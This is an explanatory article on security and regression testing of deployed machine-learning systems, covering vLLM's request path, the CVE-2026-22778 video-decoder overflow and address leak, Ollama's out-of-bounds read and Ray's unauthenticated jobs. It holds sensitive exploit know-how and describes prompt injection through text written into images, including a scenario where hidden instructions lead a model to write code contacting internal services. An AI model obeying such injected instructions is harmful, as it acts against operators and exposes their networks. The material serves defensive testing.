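# Security testing and regression testing of deployed machine-learning systems

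## What a deployed machine-learning system consists of and how it is tested

A deployed machine-learning system is a trained model and the software, configuration and hardware that serve it to users. The model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for combining them with an input. The rest is ordinary software: web interfaces that receive requests, decoders that unpack images and video, schedulers that divide work among graphics processors (GPUs), and caches that hold earlier results for reuse. The central program is the inference server, which loads a model, receives requests and computes answers. vLLM, SGLang and Ollama are widely used examples.

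Security testing searches a deployed system for behaviour that an attacker could use. Regression testing checks that what worked before a change still works after it. Much academic work on machine-learning security has dealt with the model alone, mainly with adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered slightly to make a model misjudge them. For *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), Evtimov, Cui and colleagues had full access to deployed systems with millions of users. The vulnerabilities they found often lay in the program logic that combined the outputs of several models, and more accurate models would not have removed them. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) makes a similar case about inference servers, whose bugs can affect the availability of a service and the correctness of its answers.

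### The path of one request

Suppose a user sends a photo of a street sign to a service that runs vLLM and asks what the sign means. In security engineering, a component "trusts" an input when it uses the input without checking it. Each component that helps produce the answer trusts a different input.

The request first reaches a gateway, a web server between the internet and the inference server. The gateway checks the caller's key, limits the number of requests and forwards only those for permitted paths. vLLM can also check a key, but its *Security* guide for operators warns that the check covers only paths that begin with /v1, /v2 or /inference. A caller without a key can still use /invocations, which runs the same model. On a server that generates text, the unprotected paths also include /pause, which halts generation, and /update_weights, which can alter the model. vLLM therefore relies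 on the gateway to block these paths.

Behind the gateway, vLLM runs three kinds of process, according to its *Architecture Overview*. An API server process handles the web request, loads the photograph and prepares the text. An engine core process schedules requests and manages the cache. One worker process per GPU runs the model. A machine with four GPUs therefore normally has six processes.

A user may submit a photograph as a link, which lets the user choose where the server connects. *GHSA-3f6c-7fw2-ppm4*, an entry in the vulnerability database OSV, describes how vLLM's media loader accepted links to addresses inside the operator's own network, allowing an attack called server-side request forgery. Operators can now restrict downloads to a list of domains.

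Next, a media decoder unpacks the file into pixels. A small compressed file can expand into gigabytes, so by default vLLM rejects downloads above 256 MB and images above about 179 million pixels. For audio, vLLM now limits the number of decoded bytes as well as the duration, because a forged sample rate in the file's header could make a long recording look short. A separate neural network, the encoder, then converts the pixels into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that the language model can process alongside text (Red Hat, 2025).

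Meanwhile, the server places the question in a template that adds the operator's standing instructions. The tokenizer splits the resulting text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model receives the instructions, question and image as one sequence. No later component checks that the model treats text in the image as content to describe rather than as instructions to follow. An attacker can exploit this by writing instructions into the image, a technique called prompt injection.

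Gordic, in *Inside vLLM*, traces the following steps through the program's code. The scheduler combines the request with those of other users into a batch. The GPU processes the whole prompt and then generates the answer one token at a time, keeping intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache. The cache consists of blocks that hold 16 tokens each by default, so a prompt of 17 tokens occupies two. At every step the model computes a score for each entry in the vocabulary, and the sampler turns these scores into a choice. If token *i* has score *z<sub>i</sub>*, its probability is

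p<sub>i</sub> = exp(z<sub>i</sub>/T) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(z<sub>j</sub>/T),

where *T* is the temperature. A high temperature flattens the probabilities. At temperature 0 the sampler always takes the token with the highest score, a setting called greedy decoding.

When two requests begin with the same text, vLLM reuses the cached blocks of the earlier one. This prefix caching shortens the wait for the first token, so an attacker who guesses the start of another user's prompt can tell from the response time whether the guess was right. According to vLLM, researchers could distinguish cache hits from misses almost perfectly with prefixes of just eight tokens. Operators can prevent this by attaching a secret value, called a salt, to each customer's requests, but vLLM shares the cache by default. A related problem can arise when clients label images with their own identifiers. If two clients use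 the same identifier for different images, the server answers both from whichever image arrived first.

### Memory errors, access errors and unsafe files

A program stores incoming data in a buffer, a block of memory of fixed size. A buffer overflow occurs when the program writes more data than the buffer can hold and overwrites neighbouring memory. For example, on a simplified machine, an eight-byte buffer might be followed by four bytes that hold the location of the instruction the program will run after its current task. If the program copies a 12-byte input into the buffer without checking its length, the first eight bytes fill the buffer and the last four replace the stored location. An attacker who chooses those four bytes well controls what the program does next. This can allow remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands of their choice on a machine over the network.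 If the bytes are badly chosen, the program may crash, or it may continue with a corrupted value and no visible sign of trouble.

Overflows occur on the stack, which holds data for function calls in progress, and on the heap, which holds data that a program requests memory for as it runs, such as a decoded image. The *Secure by Design Alert*, issued by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, calls buffer overflows "unforgivable defects" because effective ways to prevent them have long existed. Languages such as Python and Rust check lengths automatically, while C and C++ leave the check to the programmer. CISA cautions that writing one part of a product in a memory-safe language does not fix unsafe code in the libraries it calls. This applies to inference servers such as vLLM, much of which is written in Python but which relies on media libraries in C and C++.

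An out-of-bounds read is the reverse error. If a program sends 12 bytes from an 8-byte block, the last four come from adjacent memory, which may hold other data, perhaps a password or part of another user's prompt. They may also reveal a memory address, which can weaken address randomisation. Modern operating systems place a program's code, stack and heap at new random positions each time it starts, so an attacker with an overflow does not know which location to write to. Distances within a region usually stay the same, however, so one leaked address can reveal the others in that region. A read error that looks minor on its own can therefore make an overflow usable.

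An attacker can exploit an access-control error without corrupting memory. Such an error is a missing or wrong check of who a caller is (authentication) or what that caller may do (authorization). vLLM's unprotected /update_weights path lacks authentication. The path for loading an adapter, a small add-on that changes a model's behaviour, requires a key. But if an operator switches that feature on and gives administrators and customers the same key, any customer can change the model for everyone, because there is no authorization check to limit who may load an adapter.

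Unsafe deserialization is rebuilding program objects from received data in a way that can run code specified in that data. For instance, a file in Python's pickle format can specify functions for the program to call while loading it, so whoever writes the file can decide what runs. vLLM loads some of its own cache files from disk in formats that permit this, and does not verify their integrity. According to its guide, operators should protect the cache directory as carefully as the installation.

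These errors are all common. The non-profit MITRE maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of mistake. Its *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks missing authorization fourth, out-of-bounds writes fifth, out-of-bounds reads eighth, deserialization of untrusted data fifteenth and missing authentication twenty-first. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) reports that 41.5% of the entries in CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities belong to types that have appeared in the Top 25 nearly every year since 2019.

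### CVE numbers and severity scores

A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. Its number contains a year and a serial number, as in CVE-2025-46570, the timing leak in vLLM's prefix cache. The CVE identifies a flaw in a particular product, and a CWE number identifies the type of mistake behind it. MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge* says that weakness information "helps explain what allowed it to happen".

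Most entries also carry a severity score from 0 to 10. In version 3.1 of the usual scoring system, CVSS, scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as high and scores from 9.0 as critical. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2016* (2026), for example, concerns a network socket that vLLM opened on all interfaces when several machines shared a model. Its score is 7.5. The underlying ratings are that an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, with little difficulty, without an account and without help from a user, and that the attack harms availability but neither confidentiality nor integrity. Each rating stands for a number, and for a flaw whose effects stay within one component the calculation is

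exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89  
impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)] = 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.60

C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, each 0 for no loss and 0.56 for a high loss. The sum, 7.48, rounds up to 7.5. If all three losses were high, the same flaw would score 9.8, which is typical for remote code execution without a login.

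The score describes the flaw but does not account for how vLLM is installed. An operator who runs it on a single machine, for example, never opens this socket. The ratings also merit a closer reading than the title, because the entry's summary mentions "data exposure" but its score includes no loss of confidentiality.

### Methods of security testing

Static analysis examines source code without running it, and can flag a copy operation that lacks a length check. Fuzzing runs a program on many generated or mutated inputs to find those that make it fail. Every such test needs a test oracle, a rule for deciding whether an output is a failure. The simplest oracle for a fuzzer is whether the program crashes, but the 12-byte input above may not crash it. CISA therefore recommends running tests with tools such as AddressSanitizer, which adds checks to the program so that it stops when it accesses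 memory outside a block. These tools find errors only in code that the tests run.

In penetration testing, specialists attack a running system within agreed limits and try to chain its flaws together. Red-teaming starts from an adversary's goal and allows a wider range of methods. For language models, it usually means trying to draw forbidden or harmful behaviour out of the model. A convincing test of a defence needs an adaptive attack, which the tester designs or optimises against the particular defence or version under test. Evtimov and colleagues point out that attackers who knew how a defence worked have consistently beaten defences with high scores on fixed benchmarks.

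### Methods of regression testing

The basic tool is a fixed suite of inputs with expected results, which engineers run after every change. The suite can include security regression tests, which check that a fixed vulnerability has not returned or that a defence still works. For the overflow above, a minimal test would send the same 12 bytes again. A better one would also try 9 bytes, 16 bytes and other file formats, because the mistake is the missing length check and the 12-byte file is only one way to reach it. Finding the mistake takes some care, because analysts sometimes classify a vulnerability by its outcome instead of the condition that caused it, according to Alec Summers, who leads the CVE and CWE projects at MITRE, in Help Net Security's *The case for fixing CWE weakness patterns* (2026).

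Google's developer course *Production ML systems* recommends comparing each new version of a model with its predecessor before release, to catch a sudden loss of quality, and with a fixed threshold, to catch slow decline. If a team tolerates a loss of half a percentage point per release, quality can fall by five points over ten releases without any version failing the comparison with its predecessor. The course also advises loading the new model in an isolated copy of the server, because the model may need operations that the server lacks.

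An average score doesn't show which individual cases got worse. Suppose an old model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and a new one answers 91. The new model may have gained six correct answers and lost five. Each of those five is a negative flip, a case the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. A robustness negative flip is the equivalent for attacks, a case where testers found no successful attack on the old model but find one on the new model.

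Teams often collect such requirements in a release gate, a set of test results that a new version must reach before deployment. Many then run a canary release, which sends a small share of traffic to the new version before everyone receives it. On a service with a million requests a day, a 1% canary handles 10,000 of them, so a fault that affects one request in 10,000 will appear about once a day. The canary will not reveal a vulnerability to an attack that nobody attempts while it runs. If something goes wrong, the operator can roll back to the previous version. A rollback also undoes any security fix in the update, and it cannot retrieve data that has already leaked.

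### Why machine learning makes both harder

The same request can produce different answers. Some of this variation is deliberate because the sampler draws tokens at random. A tester can suppress that randomness by setting the temperature to 0, but Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that answers can still vary. In its experiment, a large Qwen3 model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and gave 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City".

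The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, while 0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) gives 0.1. In GPU routines, the order depends partly on the batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the service. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one is selected, and everything after that token may change. With routines that keep the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were the same, but a speed test that had taken 26 seconds took 42 even after some optimisation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% in SGLang. If an operator uses fixed-order routines only during testing, the results are repeatable but come from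 a different configuration than the one users get.

Hardware adds further variation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared runs that differed only in GPU type, GPU count and batch size, and found that accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, could vary by up to 9%. For one 8-billion-parameter model on four GPUs, the standard deviation of accuracy was 8.39% on AIME'24 and 1.41% on a set of 500 problems. One changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points on the 30-problem set and 0.2 points on the 500-problem set, so a team that blocks releases over a two-point drop on 30 problems will mostly be reacting to noise.

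Variation affects security tests too. If an attack on a model succeeds in 1% of attempts, a tester who tries it once has a 99% chance of missing it. An attacker who tries it 300 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Often there is also no single right answer to test against. A decoder either returns the correct pixels or it does not, but thousands of different summaries of a report may be acceptable. Testers then rely on partial oracles, which check whether the output has the required format, whether human raters prefer it, or whether another model grades it well. A test suite also cannot cover every possible sequence of tokens. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) calculates that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10<sup>93</sup> sequences of 20 tokens. The lack of a precise specification weakens defences too. A programmer can reject any input longer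 than eight bytes, but Evtimov and colleagues found that for many systems nobody can say exactly what an invalid image is.

A small change to one part of a deployed system can alter its behaviour anywhere. New weights affect every answer at once, and so can a new prompt, compiler or GPU. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, traced one puzzling result to a model's prompt template, which inserted the current date. Test runs that continued past midnight used a different prompt, and for that reason alone up to 37.6% of the answers differed between GPUs. They also examined autotuning, in which software times several versions of a GPU routine and keeps the fastest. Autotuning on three types of GPU chose the same version for only three of nine typical calculations. Repeating the search on the same GPU changed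 the choice for one of the nine.

### Four combinations

Normal conditions are ordinary use, while under adversarial conditions someone chooses inputs, timing or volume to cause harm. Either condition can expose a fault in the software or in the model, which gives four combinations of condition and fault location.

| | Normal conditions | Adversarial conditions |
|---|---|---|
| **Software** | Serving bugs degrade Claude's answers in 2025 | A video file overflows a buffer in vLLM's decoder |
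| **Model** | A retrained moderation model misses a kind of violent image that its predecessor caught | Faint noise added to a violent image makes the moderation model pass it |

Software faults are common in ordinary use. In *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 929 real bugs from five inference engines and traced them to 28 kinds of root cause. The textbook chapter *Security and Privacy* describes attacks on the model itself, in which the attacker searches for an adversarial example by looking for a small change δ to an input x such that f(x + δ) = o, where f is the model and o is the output the attacker wants.

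The combinations describe tests better than faults, because one fault can belong to several combinations. For example, if two vLLM clients happen to label different images "photo1", one of them gets an answer about the wrong image. A client who copies another's label on purpose can use the same fault to learn about a private image. An attack can also pass from the model to the software. vLLM offers an optional demonstration tool that runs model-written code in a container that is not isolated from the network by default. Instructions hidden in a photograph could lead the model to write code that contacts the operator's internal services, some of which accept connections without any check.

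## A buffer overflow in the video decoder of vLLM

On 2 February 2026 NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, published CVE-2026-22778, a flaw that let an attacker run commands on a vLLM server by sending it a link to a video. It was present from version 0.8.3 until version 0.14.1 fixed it. The flaw combined two mistakes: an error message revealed a memory address, and a video decoder wrote past the end of a buffer.

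GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) rates the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10 and notes that it affected only servers with a video model. OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* cites more than three million monthly downloads of vLLM, but that figure does not show how many servers accepted video. An assessment dated 3 February in MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) listed no known exploitation and rated the attack as automatable.

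### How the decoder overflowed

vLLM does not decode video itself. It downloaded the file and passed the bytes to OpenCV, a computer-vision library, which passed them to FFmpeg, a media library that supports many formats. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026) follows this path to FFmpeg's decoder for JPEG2000, an image format that some videos use for their frames. An operator who never intended to accept JPEG2000 still ran this decoder, because it came with OpenCV.

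These frames store brightness separately from colour. Each of the two colour channels has half the width and half the height of the brightness channel, and the decoder reserves a separate buffer for each channel. At one byte per value, a frame *W* pixels wide and *H* pixels high needs *W* × *H* bytes for brightness and a quarter of that for each colour channel.

A field in the file states which channel is which. The decoder followed this field without checking that the data would fit the chosen buffer, so a file could direct the brightness data into a colour buffer. The number of bytes written past the end was

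W × H − (W/2 × H/2) = 0.75 × W × H.

The decoder wrote 9,600 bytes for a 150-by-64-pixel frame into a 2,400-byte buffer, and the remaining 7,200 bytes overwrote neighbouring memory. vLLM's limit on image size does not prevent this, because even a tiny frame can trigger the overflow.

The buffer was on the heap, where programs also keep the addresses of functions they will call later, so an overflow there can change which code the program runs. The data next to the buffer depends on how the software was compiled and on its earlier memory requests, so the same file can have different effects on two servers.

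### Why the attack needed a leaked address

Address randomisation hides the location of the code an attacker wants to reach, and a wrong guess will usually crash the process. According to NVD, there are about 4 billion possible locations. At one guess per second, trying them all would take more than 120 years.

The error message removed most of that protection. When a client sent an invalid image, the Python imaging library PIL raised an error whose text included the heap address of the object holding the file, and vLLM returned this text to the client. Since the distance from that object to the system's code libraries varied little, the address reduced the libraries' possible locations from about 4 billion (2<sup>32</sup>) to about eight (2<sup>3</sup>). One error message therefore revealed about 29 of the 32 unknown bits.

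Either flaw was much weaker without the other. The leak revealed a number but changed nothing on the server. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3408* (2026), which concerns the same leak in other parts of vLLM, gives a score of 5.3. Its ratings match those of a remote attack without a login, except that the only harm is a low loss of confidentiality, which counts as 0.22:

3.89 + 6.42 × 0.22 ≈ 5.30.

The overflow alone could crash the server, but to take control of it, an attacker still had to find the right address. A team that ranks flaws one at a time could reasonably have given the leak a low priority. A leak can also be serious by itself if it exposes the contents of memory, as one in Ollama did.

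### Why an API key did not stop it

A standard installation of vLLM has no authentication, so anyone who can reach the server over the network can send it a video link. An operator can require an API key, but according to GitLab, the attack still worked without one through the invocations route.

This is the unprotected /invocations path mentioned earlier, which vLLM provides for compatibility with SageMaker, Amazon's service for hosting models. OSV's entry lists it as /v1/invocations, which the key would protect, but vLLM's guide lists it as /invocations.

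A gateway that blocks /invocations keeps out callers without a key but not customers who have one, because the overflow occurs while the server handles a permitted kind of request. An attacker can easily get a key on a public service where anyone can open an account. Limiting downloads to approved domains helps only if attackers cannot upload files to those domains, and the example list in vLLM's guide includes github.com, where users can upload files. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* offers no workaround that meets the company's criteria for ease of use and stability. OX Security advised operators who could not update to consider disabling video.

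### What the fix changed

Version 0.14.1 addressed both flaws in the chain. vLLM's developers added a function that removes memory addresses from error messages before the server returns them. They also moved to a newer release of OpenCV, which fixes the buffer overflow according to OX Security. The decoder still ran with the server's permissions, so a similar flaw could again put the whole server at risk.

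Google had published the overflow on 9 September 2025, 146 days before the vLLM entry, as a flaw in FFmpeg versions before 8.0 (MITRE's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025)). Red Hat says the vLLM attack depends on this flaw. Installing vLLM also installed OpenCV's Python package, which contained its own compiled copy of FFmpeg 5.1.

Such a copy is called a bundled dependency. Updating FFmpeg through the operating system does not update the copy inside OpenCV. The system's copy was often vulnerable as well. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025) lists a fix for release 24.04 but none for 22.04, 20.04 or 18.04, with the explanation "backport too intrusive". Backporting means adapting a fix to an older version of a program. Debian's *CVE-2025-9951* lists the distribution's FFmpeg 5.1.7 package as vulnerable.

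OpenCV's package had caused the same problem before. GitLab's *GHSA-jh2j-j4j9-crg3* (2024) records that versions before 4.8.1.78 included a vulnerable copy of libwebp, a library for WebP images. Bundling divides the responsibility for a fix among several groups. FFmpeg's developers can repair the decoder, but OpenCV's packagers must then include the repair, vLLM's developers must require the new package, and operators must install it.

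### Early research on bugs in machine-learning software

Stevens, Hong and colleagues had described this type of attack nine years earlier in *Summoning Demons* (2017), which argued that work on adversarial examples had overlooked bugs in the programs that run the models. They assumed an attacker who could read the source code and supply some of the inputs, and who mainly wanted to corrupt results without anyone noticing.

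Researchers divided a machine-learning program into components and asked what a bug in each would allow. The component that reads files and extracts features is the most exposed, because every outside input passes through it. Missing checks there can lead to wrong predictions, crashes or code execution. In the components that train a model or compute its predictions, failures are likely to come from numerical errors: a value too large for its format, lost precision, or a "not a number" result that spreads through later calculations. Such a result can also make a training program run forever by keeping it from reaching its stopping condition.

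Ordinary fuzzers look for crashes, so they miss wrong predictions that don't crash the program. Stevens and colleagues therefore developed steered fuzzing, which makes the program crash when a prediction is wrong. In one test, they started with a photograph in which OpenCV correctly found a face. They changed the program to exit normally after a real memory error, which hid such errors from the fuzzer, and to crash whenever it found no face. The fuzzer, American Fuzzy Lop, then searched for inputs that made OpenCV miss the face.

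After 10.1 million mutations, the method produced a valid JPEG file that Google Photos displayed as a face but OpenCV rendered incorrectly and failed to recognise. The method worked in all five trials. Because the file exploited the image reader, creating it required no knowledge of the face-detection model.

Their second main target was Malheur, a program that groups similar reports on malicious software. A damaged archive file could overwrite Malheur's table of features in memory, including rows from other people's files, so an attacker could change how the program grouped those files. The researchers demonstrated this with address randomisation switched off, and noted that a real attacker would need a separate information leak. vLLM's error message leaked this kind of information.

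They found seven bugs. Three, which allowed code execution or a crash, received CVE numbers. The bugs that only corrupted results received none, and developers marked many of them "won't fix". A vulnerability scanner that relies on CVE entries would therefore have missed the bugs that steered fuzzing was meant to find.

In *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2017) studied three frameworks, the general-purpose toolkits developers use to build and run models. They counted lines of code and dependencies, and searched for flaws with conventional methods, mainly fuzzing.

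| Framework | Lines of code | Dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | more than 887,000 | 97 Python modules |
| Torch | more than 590,000 | 48 Lua modules |
| Caffe | more than 127,000 | 137 libraries |

The dependency counts use different units, so they can't be used to rank the frameworks. Xiao and colleagues also found dozens of flaws. The 15 with CVE numbers were all in packages that the frameworks used, and 11 of those were in OpenCV, the library that later passed vLLM's video files to the faulty decoder.

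They identified three places where an attacker could supply harmful data: the input to a finished model, the training data, and a model file that somebody else had made. They described three kinds of harm from malformed inputs:

- **Crash or hang.** Given an empty list, a function in the numerical library NumPy entered a loop that never ended. A crafted sound file used this to freeze a sample program that classified city noises. Twelve of the 15 CVEs carried only this kind of threat.
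- **Altered prediction.** A faulty reader for BMP images could write data to the wrong place in memory, potentially over the classification result. An attacker might also make the program skip the model altogether. Xiao and colleagues presented these as possibilities and did not report a demonstration.
- **Takeover.** Another fault in the BMP reader trusted the file's statement of how many colours its palette contained. The buffer held 256 entries of four bytes each, and a larger number caused an overflow. With a crafted image, the researchers gained remote control of a sample program in Caffe.

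The two groups disagreed about who had established the danger in OpenCV. Stevens and colleagues reported that its maintainers had acknowledged three vulnerabilities. Xiao and colleagues wrote that Stevens's group had found no vulnerabilities that OpenCV's developers confirmed, and cited their own working takeover and accepted fixes.

Reports of such flaws then increased. In *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2024) identified 3,049 vulnerabilities in five projects, including 563 in OpenCV. Official vulnerability entries for TensorFlow grew from 34 in 2020 to 407 by January 2023. Part of that rise may reflect better reporting, since TensorFlow was the only one of the five to publish its own security advisories.

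### Whether an overflow is "strictly more powerful"

Stevens and colleagues claimed that inputs that exploit implementation bugs allow "strictly more powerful attacks" than classic adversarial techniques. Taken literally, this means that such inputs let an attacker do everything adversarial examples allow, and more.

The claim is correct about the results of a successful takeover. A perturbed image changes the model's answer to that image, while an attacker who controls the server can change the answer to every image, read other users' prompts, copy the weights or attack other machines on the network.

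The two attacks have different requirements, however.

| | Perturbed image | Overflow in vLLM's decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness needed | A model that misjudges some slightly altered inputs | A specific bug in the installed version |
| Knowledge needed | The model, or enough of its answers to guide a search | The software build and an address in memory |
| Access needed | Any way of showing the model an image, including a camera | A way of submitting a file or link |
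| Effect | A wrong answer to that input | Control of the server |
| Usual remedy | Retraining, which may leave other weak inputs | An update that removes the bug |

When a camera feeds its pictures directly to a model, a perturbed image may succeed where a malformed file may not, because the attacker can put a printed pattern in front of the lens but cannot choose the bytes of the file. Xiao and colleagues considered malformed input less likely in such closed systems, but still possible if an attacker tampers with the sensor or imitates its messages to a cloud server.

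Many implementation bugs also don't let an attacker take over the system. A file that only crashes the server cannot make the model label a stop sign as a speed limit. Stevens and colleagues found a rounding error in Malheur that they could not use to change any result. Their misread photograph caused a missed face, as an adversarial example can, but required no information about the model. The claim therefore holds for bugs that allow code execution, on systems where an attacker can reach them and the operator has not yet installed the fix, but not for implementation bugs in general.

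Testing a model against perturbed images doesn't replace testing its decoder for security bugs, or vice versa. An attacker can take over the server through a decoder bug even if the model resists every known image perturbation, and a decoder with no bugs will still pass a perturbed image to the model unchanged.

### Tests that would have caught the chain

Dependency scanning compares the components of a system with databases of known flaws. From 9 September 2025, it could have matched OpenCV's copy of FFmpeg 5.1 to the published overflow, but only if the scanner checked the compiled libraries inside each package. A scanner that read only the list of Python packages would have found OpenCV but not FFmpeg. Scans also had to run on a schedule, not just at each release, because the flaw became public while existing vLLM installations stayed the same.

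A match still needs checking. The repaired package for Ubuntu 24.04 is version 6.1.1, so a rule that flags everything below 8.0 would raise a false alarm. A server without a video model might contain the faulty library but never send it a file. Operators can also remove decoders they don't need. Developers of the document-processing project Unstructured replaced the standard OpenCV packages with a build that omits FFmpeg, which removed 14 known vulnerabilities from their container images.

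Fuzzing the media path could have found the overflow before anyone published it. The test would feed mutated videos to the function that vLLM uses to load them, so that each file passes through OpenCV and FFmpeg as it would in service. Three details matter:

- The starting files must include videos with JPEG2000 frames. Random changes to a video in another format are very unlikely to produce a valid JPEG2000 stream, so the faulty code would never run.
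- The mutations should change fields in the file's structure, such as the channel definitions, while keeping the rest readable. Otherwise the decoder will reject most files early.
- The testers should compile OpenCV and FFmpeg with AddressSanitizer, which would stop the program at the first byte beyond the 2,400-byte buffer.

The model does not need to run during this test. Xiao and colleagues found that fuzzers guided by code coverage, which favour inputs that reach new parts of a program, work poorly on models because almost every image passes through the same calculations. A decoder has many branches for different formats and options, so coverage is useful there. Stopping after the decoder also means the test needs no GPU. Later fuzzers for inference servers look instead for faults that arise when many requests interact.

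Testers can also find files that a decoder misreads without any memory error. The video-loading code in vLLM 0.25.0 offers four decoders, with OpenCV as the default. Testers can decode the same file with each and compare the frames, allowing for small rounding differences. A large disagreement would reveal faults like the misread photograph that Stevens and colleagues produced. Each decoder also needs its own fuzzing, since switching decoders replaces the code that handles untrusted files.

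The leak required the simplest test, in which a tester sends a damaged image to the server and searches the response for anything that looks like a memory address. In 2017 Stevens and colleagues suggested PIL as a filter against harmful images, and it rejected all but seven of the 3,197 files that crashed OpenCV. A test of that filter would normally count a rejected file as a success. But vLLM's rejection message contained the leaked address, so the test also has to check the server's response to a rejected file.

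The test must cover every route that accepts media, including streaming connections. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-54236 Detail*, several of vLLM's response paths bypassed the new clean-up function and still revealed addresses. The test should also use a broader search pattern than the repair did. vLLM's function removed an address only if it had lowercase hexadecimal digits and was followed by a closing bracket, so a test with the same pattern would miss addresses in any other format. The pattern proposed in OSV's entry matches any hexadecimal number with six or more digits after the usual "0x" prefix. It may flag some harmless identifiers, but an error message for an unreadable image rarely needs to contain one.

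## Missing access checks in Ollama, Ray and LiteLLM

The overflow in vLLM's video decoder was more dangerous because an attacker could reach it without a key. Missing access checks mattered more in three other programs that organisations use to run models. Ollama let strangers load a model file that made the server copy out its own memory. Ray, a framework that spreads work across many machines, ran any job it received without checking who had sent it. LiteLLM identified each caller but did not check what the caller was allowed to do on one of its endpoints. An endpoint is an address at which a program accepts one kind of request, such as /api/create in Ollama.

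### How a model file exposed Ollama's memory

Ollama runs language models on a user's computer or a company's server. Users can create a model by uploading a file in GGUF, a common format for weights. A GGUF file contains tensors, which are arrays of numbers, and records each tensor's size and position. While creating the model, Ollama can quantize the weights, converting them to a format with fewer bits per number so that the model needs less memory.

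Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (5 May 2026) describes CVE-2026-7482, an out-of-bounds read in this conversion. Ollama used the size stated in the file without checking that the file contained that much data. Suppose a file declares a tensor of one million two-byte numbers but contains only 1,000 of them. The conversion reads the 2,000 real bytes and then the next 1,998,000 bytes of the heap, and writes the results into the new model as if they were weights.

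An attacker needed three requests, none of which required a login:

1. A request to /api/blobs uploaded the file.
2. A request to /api/create started the conversion, which filled the new model with data from the heap.
3. A request to /api/push sent the model to a server of the attacker's choice.

The heap could hold users' messages, the operator's standing instructions and environment variables, which often include passwords and keys for other services. Dor Attias of Cyera told The Hacker News that engineers often connect Ollama to coding tools such as Claude Code. The output of those tools then passes through the server, so source code could leak even if nobody had pasted it into a chat. The attacker could not choose what lay beyond the buffer, but could repeat the attack as the contents of the heap changed.

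An attacker could use this data without exploiting a second flaw, unlike the memory address that vLLM leaked. The last of the three requests, however, depended on the server being able to connect to unknown machines. An operator who blocked such outgoing connections would have stopped the data from leaving this way, but the overread would still have happened.

Ollama's developers wrote the faulty function in Go, which normally checks lengths automatically. According to The Hacker News, the function used Go's "unsafe" package, which lets a programmer bypass those checks. A reviewer can search a program for uses of this package and examine each by hand.

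Version 0.17.1 fixed the flaw by comparing the declared number of elements with the size of the buffer before the conversion starts. A regression test for this fix should include a file that declares one element too many, since an extreme value might trigger another limit first. It should also include a file with a tensor whose stated position lies beyond the end of the file, because the CVE description mentions false positions as well as false sizes. The server must reject these files and still load an intact one.

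### How the missing login multiplied the memory error

The flaw has a severity score of 9.1. Its ratings are the same as for a remote attack without a login, with a high loss of confidentiality and availability but no loss of integrity. Reading too far can also crash the program, which accounts for the availability rating. The calculation is

3.89 + 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)(1 − 0)(1 − 0.56)] ≈ 9.06,

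which rounds up to 9.1. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482* lists these ratings too, but the accompanying text describes only a low loss of availability. With that rating the score would be 8.2.

If the attack had required an ordinary account, the first term would fall from 3.89 to 2.84 and the score from 9.1 to 8.1. This one-point difference understates the effect of requiring a login. In a company that gives accounts to 50 people, a login limits the attack to those 50 and anyone who steals one of their passwords. Without a login, everyone who can connect to the server can attack it, and the logs will not identify an account.

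The missing login would also have mattered less without the memory error. Strangers could still have run models at the owner's expense, but they could not have read other people's conversations this way. Together, the two flaws let strangers exploit the memory error through the open endpoints and steal those conversations.

Cyera estimates that about 300,000 Ollama servers are reachable from the internet. That figure does not show how many of them ran a vulnerable version or held anything sensitive. It also excludes servers inside company networks, where an employee or an intruder on one office computer could have sent the same three requests.

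The sources disagree about why so many servers are exposed. Cyera states that Ollama accepts connections from every network by default. Red Hat states that a default installation accepts connections only from the same machine, and attributes the exposure to configuration. The Hacker News describes Ollama's Windows program as listening at 127.0.0.1, an address a computer uses only to reach itself, which fits Red Hat's account. Operators can check whether their own servers accept outside connections by trying to connect from another machine.

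### Ray's job interface

Ray lets developers run Python programs across a cluster, a group of machines that work together. Many companies use it to train and serve models. On 28 August 2023 the security firm Bishop Fox (2023) notified Anyscale, Ray's developer, that Ray accepted jobs without authentication. A job can be any operating-system command, so anyone who could reach Ray's dashboard could run commands on the machines in the cluster.

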